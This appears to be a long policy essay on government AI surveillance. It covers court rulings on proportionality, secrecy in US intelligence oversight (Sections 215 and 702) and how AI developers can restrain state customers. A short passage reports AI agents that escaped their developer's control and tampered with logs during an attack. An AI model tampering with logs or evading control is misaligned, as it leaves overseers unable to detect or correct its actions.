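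The Supreme Court has also made it very hard to sue federal officers for damages over constitutional violations unless Congress has authorised the claim, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it refused to allow such suits for retaliation against speech. Where a suit is possible, officials have immunity unless earlier law clearly showed that their conduct was illegal. No court has ruled on the use of a language model to find protest organisers in purchased data, so the first officials to do it would have a strong defence. A person could instead ask a court to stop the practice, but would first have to show that it harms them personally, which is hard to do if the programme is secret.

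## Proportionality as a limit on AI surveillance in Europe and India

Whereas the Fourth Amendment restricts surveillance only if it counts as a search, courts in Europe and India more readily accept that surveillance affects a person's rights, and then make the government justify it. They do this with the proportionality test, which has five steps:

1. A published law must allow the measure, and it must be clear enough for people to foresee when officials might use it.
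2. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
3. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim.
4. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well.
5. The harm to people's rights must not outweigh the benefit.

A measure that fails any step is unlawful. German judges usually consider each step separately. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, combines the last three steps by asking whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society".

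Under this approach, a government may have to justify even keeping a file. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023), the court repeated its long-standing view that merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with that person's rights, whatever officials later do with it. Such information can include records of what people do in public, like attending a demonstration. A European agency that asked a language model to list likely protest organisers would have to justify collecting, storing and analysing the data, including at stages where an American agency would probably need no warrant.

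### Keeping and analysing police files

In 2001 British police arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., on suspicion of attempted robbery, and Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police refused to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, which English law let them keep indefinitely. Three levels of British courts found nothing wrong with this, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

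In *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008), all 17 judges ruled against the United Kingdom's policy on keeping DNA records. They accepted that the records help to solve crimes, but objected that the police could indefinitely keep those of anyone they had suspected, whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the offence. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities deleted more than a million DNA profiles.

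In *Automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered what police may do with records they already hold. The case involved hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham software that the state of Hesse bought in 2017. The software let police search three large databases together, along with phone records and the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Hesse's government argued that separate databases could hide important connections, as had happened during a series of murders by a neo-Nazi group. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had never used it.

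The German judges held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police process, in addition to any interference from collecting it. Older rules on reusing police data assumed that officers would read the files themselves, which limited how much they could learn. Software removes that limit and can produce something close to a full profile of a person. The interference is more serious if the police use more data, affect more people, search without a particular suspect, or rely on methods that are hard to check.

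The judges accepted that both laws had a legitimate aim and that the software was suitable and necessary. But they found the laws disproportionate, because police could analyse almost any data by almost any method to prevent crimes that nobody yet had a specific reason to expect. For such a serious intrusion, the police need facts that indicate an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. They must know what type of incident may happen, that it may happen within a foreseeable time, and enough about the people involved to direct the search mostly at them.

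The judges struck down the Hamburg provision immediately but let Hesse keep its own until the end of September 2023 under stricter conditions, such as a written explanation for each search. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023), the court's summary, explains that the judges assessed each law by everything it permitted, including the use of AI, even though the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available. Hamburg's police had never used their law, so the people who challenged it could not have shown that the police had searched for them. In the United States, being unable to show this would probably have ended their case.

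### Secret risk scores

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could combine 17 categories of data from different agencies. It gave people points for signs of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's score passed a threshold, officials could file a risk report and keep it for two years without telling the person.

The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but it kept the risk model secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the description. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, since the government put welfare fraud alone at €500 million to €1 billion. But they could not tell whether the system, which officials had used only in "problem districts", was singling people out because they were poor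 or had an immigrant background.

The judges decided that the law did not strike a fair balance and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. A government that scored people with a language model would find it harder to satisfy these judges, because even the model's developers cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

### Facial recognition

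Police in South Wales scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017, and probably again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. Their software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful, mainly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The police had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges thought the scanning was proportionate because its effect on Bridges was negligible. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed scanning.

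The facts of *Glukhin* are closer to repression. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. The police found pictures of him online, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of his demonstration. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove they had used it on him. The Strasbourg judges still accepted that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had found him so quickly.

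In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that no pressing social need justified using a technology as intrusive as facial recognition on a peaceful protester over a minor offence. But the court expressly declined to decide whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024) points out that the judgment could still allow police to use it if a country has detailed rules and strong safeguards.

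Proportionality protects people only while their government obeys court rulings. The judgment awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but Russia had left the Convention system in September 2022, almost ten months before the judgment, and Russian law now forbids carrying out such rulings. By 2022 Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition.

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific limits. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The rules are looser when police search recorded images afterwards, as Russian police apparently did when they first identified Glukhin.

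An EU country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Germany's lower house voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live facial recognition and AI, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026). The bill got the required absolute majority only in a second vote on 25 September, as ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reports, and the upper house approved it the same day.

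### India's right to privacy

India's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017). K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, an identity system that holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people. The government argued that the constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. Nine judges unanimously held that it did, and that the state may interfere with privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means.

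A smaller panel applied the test to Aadhaar in 2018. By four votes to one, it let the government require Aadhaar for welfare payments. But the judges struck down rules that made people link it to their bank accounts and phone numbers. They also struck down a provision that let an official disclose Aadhaar data on national security grounds without a judge's involvement, and cut how long authorities could keep records of each use from five years to six months.

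India's data protection law of 2023 offers much less protection against the state. It lets the central government exempt any of its agencies for reasons including security and public order. An exempt agency would still have to comply with *Puttaswamy*, but someone would have to take it to court to enforce the ruling.

### A search for likely extremists

Suppose a German police force wants a language model to search all its files and list likely extremists. The police are not investigating a particular plot. The files cover five million people, including victims and witnesses.

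Under the 2023 ruling, the force could not rely on its general powers. A legislature would have to decide which kinds of data and methods the police may use. To allow searches before there was an identifiable danger, the legislature would have to explicitly rule out self-learning systems. That exclusion would probably cover a finished language model, even though it no longer learns while the police are using it, because the judges were worried about software whose conclusions nobody can easily check.

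Preventing extremist violence is a legitimate aim, but listing people with extreme opinions is much harder to defend, and the European Court of Human Rights gives data about political views extra protection. The search would probably pass the suitability test, because the model only has to help achieve the aim, and the necessity test, because officers could not read five million files themselves.

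The search would fail the balancing test. Suppose 500 of the five million people are planning violence. At the error rates in the earlier false-alarm example, the model would list 495 planners and about 5,000 innocent people. The German judges consider an interference more serious if it exposes uninvolved people to investigation, and particularly serious if a machine assesses how dangerous someone is. Here the police have no facts about a specific danger that could justify such an interference.

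Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that merging police files into a permanent pool is a serious interference even before anyone searches it. He considers the current German laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits for keeping the data there.

The AI Act is another obstacle because it bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The police could try to avoid the ban by having an officer check each name against facts linked to a crime. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk, so their model probably still would. The Act requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

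A narrower search could be proportionate. Suppose an informant reports that members of a named group plan to attack a synagogue within weeks. A trained officer records the reasons for a search and limits it to files on the group and its known contacts. The search now addresses an identifiable danger to people's lives and excludes most of the five million people. The police would still need special safeguards to use a language model, including a way to find and correct its mistakes.

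The police would need the same justification for the search whether they bought the model or the state had built it. The German judges saw a danger in software from private companies and foreign states, since outsiders might secretly manipulate the data or gain access to it. State control could reduce that danger.

### Intelligence agencies

A government could avoid some of these rules by having an intelligence agency do the search. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. A model that a government lab made only for intelligence agencies and the military would therefore fall outside the Act.

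The European Convention would still apply, but it gives intelligence agencies a lot of freedom. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of communications and searches them later. The court held that governments may do this if there are safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start. It found that Britain had broken the Convention because a minister had approved the warrants and there were too few controls on the search terms analysts used. By then Britain had passed a law requiring a senior judge as well as a minister to approve warrants.

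The judges considered the interference more serious at each stage, from initial collection to when an analyst examines someone's messages. This reasoning does not fit language models well, because a model can read and assess every message before an analyst sees any of them. Much of the intrusion could therefore happen at a stage the judges treated as less serious.

According to the think tank interface, German intelligence agencies have been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years, but legislators have still not written specific rules for it. The think tank believes the agencies therefore fall short of the constitutional minimum.

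### Whether judges defer to security claims

The main criticism of proportionality is that judges defer too easily when a government cites security. Officials know more about threats than judges do, and they can describe the benefits of surveillance as lives saved, while the harm to any one person's privacy often looks small. *Bridges* supports this criticism, because the judges weighed the benefits of the whole operation against the harm to one man and held that scanning many other people did not add weight to that harm. The German judges avoided this problem by taking into account how many people were affected.

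But the government lost at least part of every European case described here. Challengers win less often than these famous cases suggest, though the cases show that judges sometimes overrule governments on policing and even on espionage.

The judges deferred to governments much more on whether they needed a tool than on how they used it. None of these European rulings rejected the government's aim, and the German and Dutch judges readily accepted that the software served a real need. The governments lost because of vague laws, missing safeguards or powers that covered too many people. A legislature can usually correct such faults and keep the tool. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, finds the same pattern in nearly three dozen earlier German rulings on security agencies' use of information. SyRI is unusual because the Dutch government gave it up.

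The 2023 ruling even led to more police data analysis in Germany, because federal and state legislators responded with what Bäuerle calls a wave of new bills. The judges had explained in detail how to make such analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting the data. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) complain that legislators have made little use of this advice. Rohrbach (2026) adds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the federal bills did not stop police from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects.

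Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil rights group, has challenged Bavaria's law. The other complaint concerns Hesse's revised law. In that case, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, told the court in March 2026 that the software is hard to audit and that the police depend on its supplier (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*).

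These challenges take years, and the police can usually keep using a tool in the meantime. Hesse passed its original law in 2018, and about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases a year relied on the part that the judges later found unconstitutional. At that rate, the police would have relied on that part in more than 50,000 cases before the ruling. S. was 11 when the police took his DNA, and he waited almost eight years for the judgment in his favour.

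## Secrecy and the oversight of classified AI programmes

Courts and legislatures can restrain a government AI programme only if they know about it. People cannot sue over surveillance they do not know about, and legislators cannot fix a law if officials keep their interpretation of it secret. Secrecy is therefore the hardest part of the objection to state control to answer, because an agency can break a good law for years before anyone tries to enforce it.

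Some secrecy is necessary, because an intelligence agency that published its targets would soon lose them. The United States therefore relies on a few bodies that are allowed to examine classified work on the public's behalf.

### Who checks secret programmes

| Body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, which agencies must by law report to them | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut funding, propose new laws |
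| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits, including reports of its own violations | Refuse permission for surveillance or order changes |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all the records of their own agency | Investigate, subpoena outside documents, recommend changes |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Publish findings and advice |

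The committees have struggled to get information. In an April letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) complained that the FBI would not explain why its searches for the messages of politicians, journalists and other sensitive groups had more than tripled in a year. A 2024 law lets some members of Congress attend the surveillance court's hearings. But Sharyl Attkisson's *(READ) Grassley, Durbin* (2025) reports that Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin objected when the Justice Department limited the number of observers and banned note-taking. Democrats will take over both committees in January 2027, but oversight may not get much tougher in the House. Baratta describes Himes, the likely chairman there, as the intelligence agencies' strongest ally in Congress.

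President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI did not track every request for a sensitive search, and urged it to start a spreadsheet. According to Senator Ron Wyden, the FBI refused because this would "require additional resources".

Trump also removed the oversight board's three Democratic members that month, which left it with one member and no quorum. Its staff still published a report on surveillance in April 2026.

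### Telephone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that almost all Americans' telephone records were relevant, because investigators might need to search any of them for links to a terrorist. Phone companies then sent the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long.

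The government kept its interpretation of Section 215 secret, although the text of the law was public. The court renewed its permission about every 90 days, but until August 2013 no judge had written an opinion explaining why the programme was legal. Wyden knew about the programme because he sat on the Senate intelligence committee. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least not knowingly.

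The court did uncover one serious violation. It had told the NSA to search the records only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. The judge concluded that this safeguard had never worked effectively, and for several months the NSA needed the court's approval for each search. But the court had relied on false descriptions of the programme for more than two years, and it allowed the collection to continue.

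Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the court's secret orders, which *The Guardian* published in June 2013. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by crediting it with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots and other threats. The oversight board then studied the classified files on the telephone programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to militants in Somalia.

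An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress banned this kind of bulk collection the next month. Under a narrower replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The replacement cost about $100 million and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA abandoned it in 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020. Officials can still use the old powers in investigations that began before then, and Wyden reports that this collection more than quadrupled in the past year.

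The programme ran for seven years under secret oversight and ended about two and a half years after Snowden exposed it. The oversight board, the appeals court and Congress were all effective once the facts were public, but they depended on an insider willing to risk prison. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act within weeks of the disclosure.

### Section 702 and searches of stored messages

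Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence can authorise this for up to a year at a time, with the surveillance court's prior approval. The agencies also obtain messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and search the stored messages for particular Americans without a warrant. Wyden notes that agencies have searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, campaign donors and a state judge who had complained about police abuses.

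Supporters reply that the system now works. A briefing from the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quotes the CIA's description of Section 702 as the "most extensively overseen" American intelligence tool. Since 2024, FBI agents have had to record their reasons for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the oversight board's staff report found that these searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that the FBI followed the newest rules 98.5% of the time. But the entire fall had happened by the end of 2024. The number then rose from 5,518 in December 2024 to 7,413 in November 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

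If the compliance rate applied to all 7,400 searches, about 110 would have broken the rules. But the rate covers only searches the FBI recorded. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department officials discovered a filtering tool in August 2024 that let agents search for Americans' messages without the FBI counting or tracking the searches.

The surveillance court found problems with such filters again on 17 March 2026. Its ruling is still secret, but *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io, 2026) summarises reports on it by WIRED and *The New York Times*. The court decided that using the filters to pick out an American's messages counts as searching for that American, so agents need the usual approvals and records. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools but approved another year of surveillance. The Justice Department is appealing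 against parts of the ruling.

The government was legally required to publish the ruling within 180 days. That deadline passed on 13 September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). On 24 November, EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the ruling.

The public therefore cannot read the decision that probably matters most for AI analysis of these messages. A language model is a far more flexible filter than the FBI's. The rules on searching for Americans were designed for searches that use a name, telephone number or other identifier. An analyst could instead ask a model which people in the database are planning to protest against the president. That question contains no identifier, so an agency might argue that the rules do not cover it, even if the answer is a list of Americans.

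A federal judge in New York has limited ordinary searches of this data. Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism before prosecutors told him that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In a ruling released in January 2025, the judge held that searching the stored messages for information about him without a warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. If higher courts agree, asking a model about a particular American could also require a warrant, but that would not settle how to treat questions that don't name anyone.

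*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) warns that agencies want to use AI on these messages as well as data they buy. It cites a *New Yorker* report suggesting that Anthropic, which objected to mass domestic surveillance, was willing to let its models analyse Section 702 data.

### The 2026 renewal debate and Executive Order 12333

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after the House failed to pass a short-term extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) had anticipated. The surveillance continued because the court's March approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, want to renew the law before the end of the year. Wyden wants the law to require a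 warrant for searches for Americans, except in emergencies. Congress had not renewed the law by late November.

Wyden also says that several administrations have relied on a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. He cannot describe it publicly. His warning about Section 215 proved correct, so this one deserves to be taken seriously.

After the lapse, Cotton and Grassley, who each chair a Senate committee, suggested that the administration could, if necessary, write a new executive order to fill the gap. Intelligence agencies already do much of their work under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It covers much of the NSA's collection abroad, including some messages to and from Americans. The surveillance court does not supervise this collection, and a president can change the order without Congress.

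If an agency used AI to analyse this material, oversight would fall mainly to its own lawyers, its inspector general and the congressional committees. Just Security also warns that foreign intelligence powers could be used in domestic politics. The Trump administration has labelled some foreign groups terrorist organisations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. These labels could give agencies a reason to investigate Americans with even weak connections to those groups.

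### Why victims can rarely sue

To sue the government in federal court, a person needs standing, which means showing that the government's conduct has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to be watching. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their own conversations. Some had paid to travel abroad and talk in person instead, but the Court did not count this expense as a harm either.

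The government had told the justices that criminal defendants would learn if prosecutors used evidence from Section 702 surveillance, and could then challenge it. But prosecutors were not telling them, and began only later that year. Snowden's leak removed the standing problem for telephone records, because the published order covered Verizon and one of the groups that sued was a Verizon customer.

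A person with standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its interception of internet traffic. An appeals court decided in 2021 that Wikimedia had enough evidence of interception to continue, but ended the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. When a case reaches a decision, judges often defer to officials on security, as one court did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

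These barriers would be even higher for someone whom an AI system had wrongly put on a secret list. That person would have to prove that the list existed, that they were on it, and that being on it had harmed them. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, sometimes lets people challenge a law that allows secret surveillance without proving that anyone has used it against them.

### The rules for AI in classified work

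The framework issued with President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from critical decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact uses and keep an inventory of them. Just Security considered the framework an important step, but objected that it gave agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

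President Trump replaced both documents on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban adds little because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance, and the government considers it lawful to buy Americans' data. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but like most presidential directives it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its promises on civil liberties as lip service.

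Officials had until 3 September 2026 to write more detailed rules: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether they met the deadline, and the public may never see the annex.

The memorandum requires the governance policy to include reporting requirements and to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is "appropriate". Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. But agencies can grant waivers and largely decide for themselves what counts as high-impact, which is how the Department of Homeland Security avoided the stricter safeguards for ELITE's address-reading model.

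### Company secrets and automated audits

Defenders of state control can reply that companies keep secrets too. California accuses OpenAI of not telling the public about most of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. But a company cannot classify its records to keep them out of court. It can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks, but cannot send one to prison.

Private ownership also does little for openness once a company takes on classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached deals with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security. The employees involved cannot reveal how officials use it there. State control could extend this secrecy to how developers train and test a model, including whether anyone has given it a secret loyalty.

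AI could make officials easier to supervise. Suppose an official makes ten improper searches in a year and auditors check a random 5% of all searches. The auditors have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one of the ten. An AI auditor could read every search. If it had a 50% chance of recognising each improper one, independently of the others, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one.

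An automated audit cannot find a search that is missing from the log. The FBI did not need AI to count the searches made with its filter or to keep a spreadsheet of sensitive requests. AI agents may also tamper with logs, as some of OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face attack. Automated audits would therefore be most useful if the logs went directly to someone outside the agency, such as the surveillance court, whose judges the president cannot dismiss.

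## How private companies can restrain a state, and what state control would remove

Even secret government programmes often need outside help. An agency that wants someone's emails usually has to get them from the company that stores them, and one that wants a frontier model has to buy it from a company. The company can refuse, go to court, tell the public, design its product so that it cannot comply, or stop dealing with the government. If the state owned the company, officials would need only the agreement of other officials.

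### Rozenshtein's theory

Rozenshtein developed the main account of this check in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). His title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold so much personal data that government surveillance depends on them. He describes three ways in which they resist:

- They do only what the law strictly requires and challenge doubtful demands in court.
- They design products that make surveillance harder, such as phones that the manufacturer cannot unlock.
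- They try to turn legislators and the public against a surveillance policy.

Rozenshtein argues that this resistance also helps Congress and the courts do their jobs. If a company insists on a court order, a judge has to examine a request that officials might otherwise have settled informally. Companies can also bring cases that the people under surveillance cannot, because they know about the demands, have standing to challenge them and can afford lawyers. In 2016 Microsoft sued over orders that stopped it from telling customers, often indefinitely, that the government had obtained their data. The Justice Department tightened its rules on such orders the next year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

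Still, companies usually comply. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each provided at least some data for about 80% of requests from American law enforcement, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter that builds on Rozenshtein's work.

The chapter explains why the same company may help the state at one time and resist it at another. Many companies cooperated after the attacks of September 2001, then resisted after Snowden's disclosures in 2013, when foreign customers began to leave. Companies also prefer fights that suit their products and business models, and they listen more to large customers than to individual users. Their attention to large customers is a bad sign for AI, since the government is one of them.

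### Companies that resisted

In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode an unlimited number of times. Apple had complied with at least 70 earlier orders to help investigators, but it fought this one publicly, arguing that the software would endanger other iPhone users.

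A judge in New York sided with Apple in a similar drug case. The California case ended without a ruling because the FBI found another way to get the data from the phone, and Apple never wrote the software. The courts left open how far the government can force a company to write code, which could matter if officials ever ordered a developer to train the refusals out of a model.

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested against the work in 2018. It also promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts.

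Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports the company's explanation that democracies should lead in AI development. Just Security reports that by May 2026 Google was among the eight companies with classified AI deals at the Pentagon.

Microsoft went further in September 2025 and cut off services a military customer was already using. *The Guardian* had reported the month before that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted phone calls. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the system let officers collect and replay millions of Palestinians' calls every day.

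Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had not noticed the breach. It does not look at customers' content in such investigations, so it examined its own business records. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

The unit apparently moved the data within days of the article, before Microsoft acted, and reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to the *Guardian* report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still sells cloud and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry. The withdrawal therefore deprived the unit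 of a supplier but probably did not end the surveillance.

Some Microsoft staff protested against the company's work for the Israeli military, but several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were reservists. Davies and Abraham report that the inquiry examined whether some staff in Israel had felt torn between the company and the army.

### Companies that helped

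Other companies have helped governments willingly. Western Union gave American intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams during the Second World War and continued for another thirty years without any legal basis. The Church Committee exposed the arrangement in the 1970s. After the 2001 attacks, Western Union began cooperating informally again.

AT&T began helping the NSA within days of the start of a new surveillance programme in October 2001. According to an engineer who exposed the arrangement, the company built a room that seemed to exist only to copy internet traffic for the agency. *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that the programme had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and gave the companies retroactive immunity. Another telecoms company claimed it had lost government contracts because it refused to help.

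Some companies sell surveillance. Flock Safety's cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, and the company sells police the ability to search the results.

PRISM, another NSA programme that Snowden revealed, is a less clear case. Under Section 702, the NSA used it to obtain emails and other communications from companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo. The companies were responding to legally binding demands. Some early reports wrongly said they had willingly given the agency direct access to their users' data, but *Cooperation or Resistance?* finds no evidence of this.

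Yahoo had challenged such demands under the law that preceded Section 702. The government threatened to seek fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost on appeal in 2008. For years, secrecy rules kept its users from learning about the case. PRISM shows how little a company can do when the law compels it to help and forbids it to tell anyone.

### What an AI developer can use

An AI developer may be able to restrain a government customer in several ways. The table shows how well each would survive under three forms of state control.

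| Means of restraint | "Any lawful use" contract | Soft nationalization | Full state ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, including the right to leave | Partly: the company can decline the sale | Weakly: officials can threaten its other business | No |
| Usage restrictions | Only where they repeat the law | Only if officials tolerate them | Only as a policy the government can change |
| Hosting the model | Partly: it may still control access on its own servers | Weakly: officials can demand control | No |
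| Trained refusals | Partly, unless the contract forbids them | Weakly: officials can demand a version without them | Only if the government keeps them |
| Staff who object or resign | Yes | Partly: secrecy rules limit what they can reveal | Partly: they can resign, but federal employees cannot legally strike |

The Pentagon is already trying to remove usage restrictions. Its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also requires officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that these terms make the government responsible for managing the risks while it is losing the procurement staff who would have to do it.

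A developer's contract terms matter most where the law is weak. If the Pentagon can lawfully buy Americans' location data, an "any lawful use" contract would let it analyse that data with the developer's model.

A proposal for civilian agencies would have gone further. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a clause saying that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that this requirement would have affected filters and other safeguards that the law did not require. The clause would also have overridden the supplier's terms of service.

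After companies objected, the agency published a revised draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version drops the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and limits the government to the uses described in each contract. A state-owned developer would have had much less room to bargain.

A developer that hosts its own model may be able to detect misuse and can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did. But the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or significantly alter it without the government's approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

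This rule has a good reason behind it, since a supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But it also prevents a supplier from stopping an abuse. A developer may not know about the abuse if its model runs on a classified network. If a developer has no technical way to enforce its limits, they depend on officials keeping their word. The judge in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon found that the company had no such way to enforce its own limits, The Washington Times reports.

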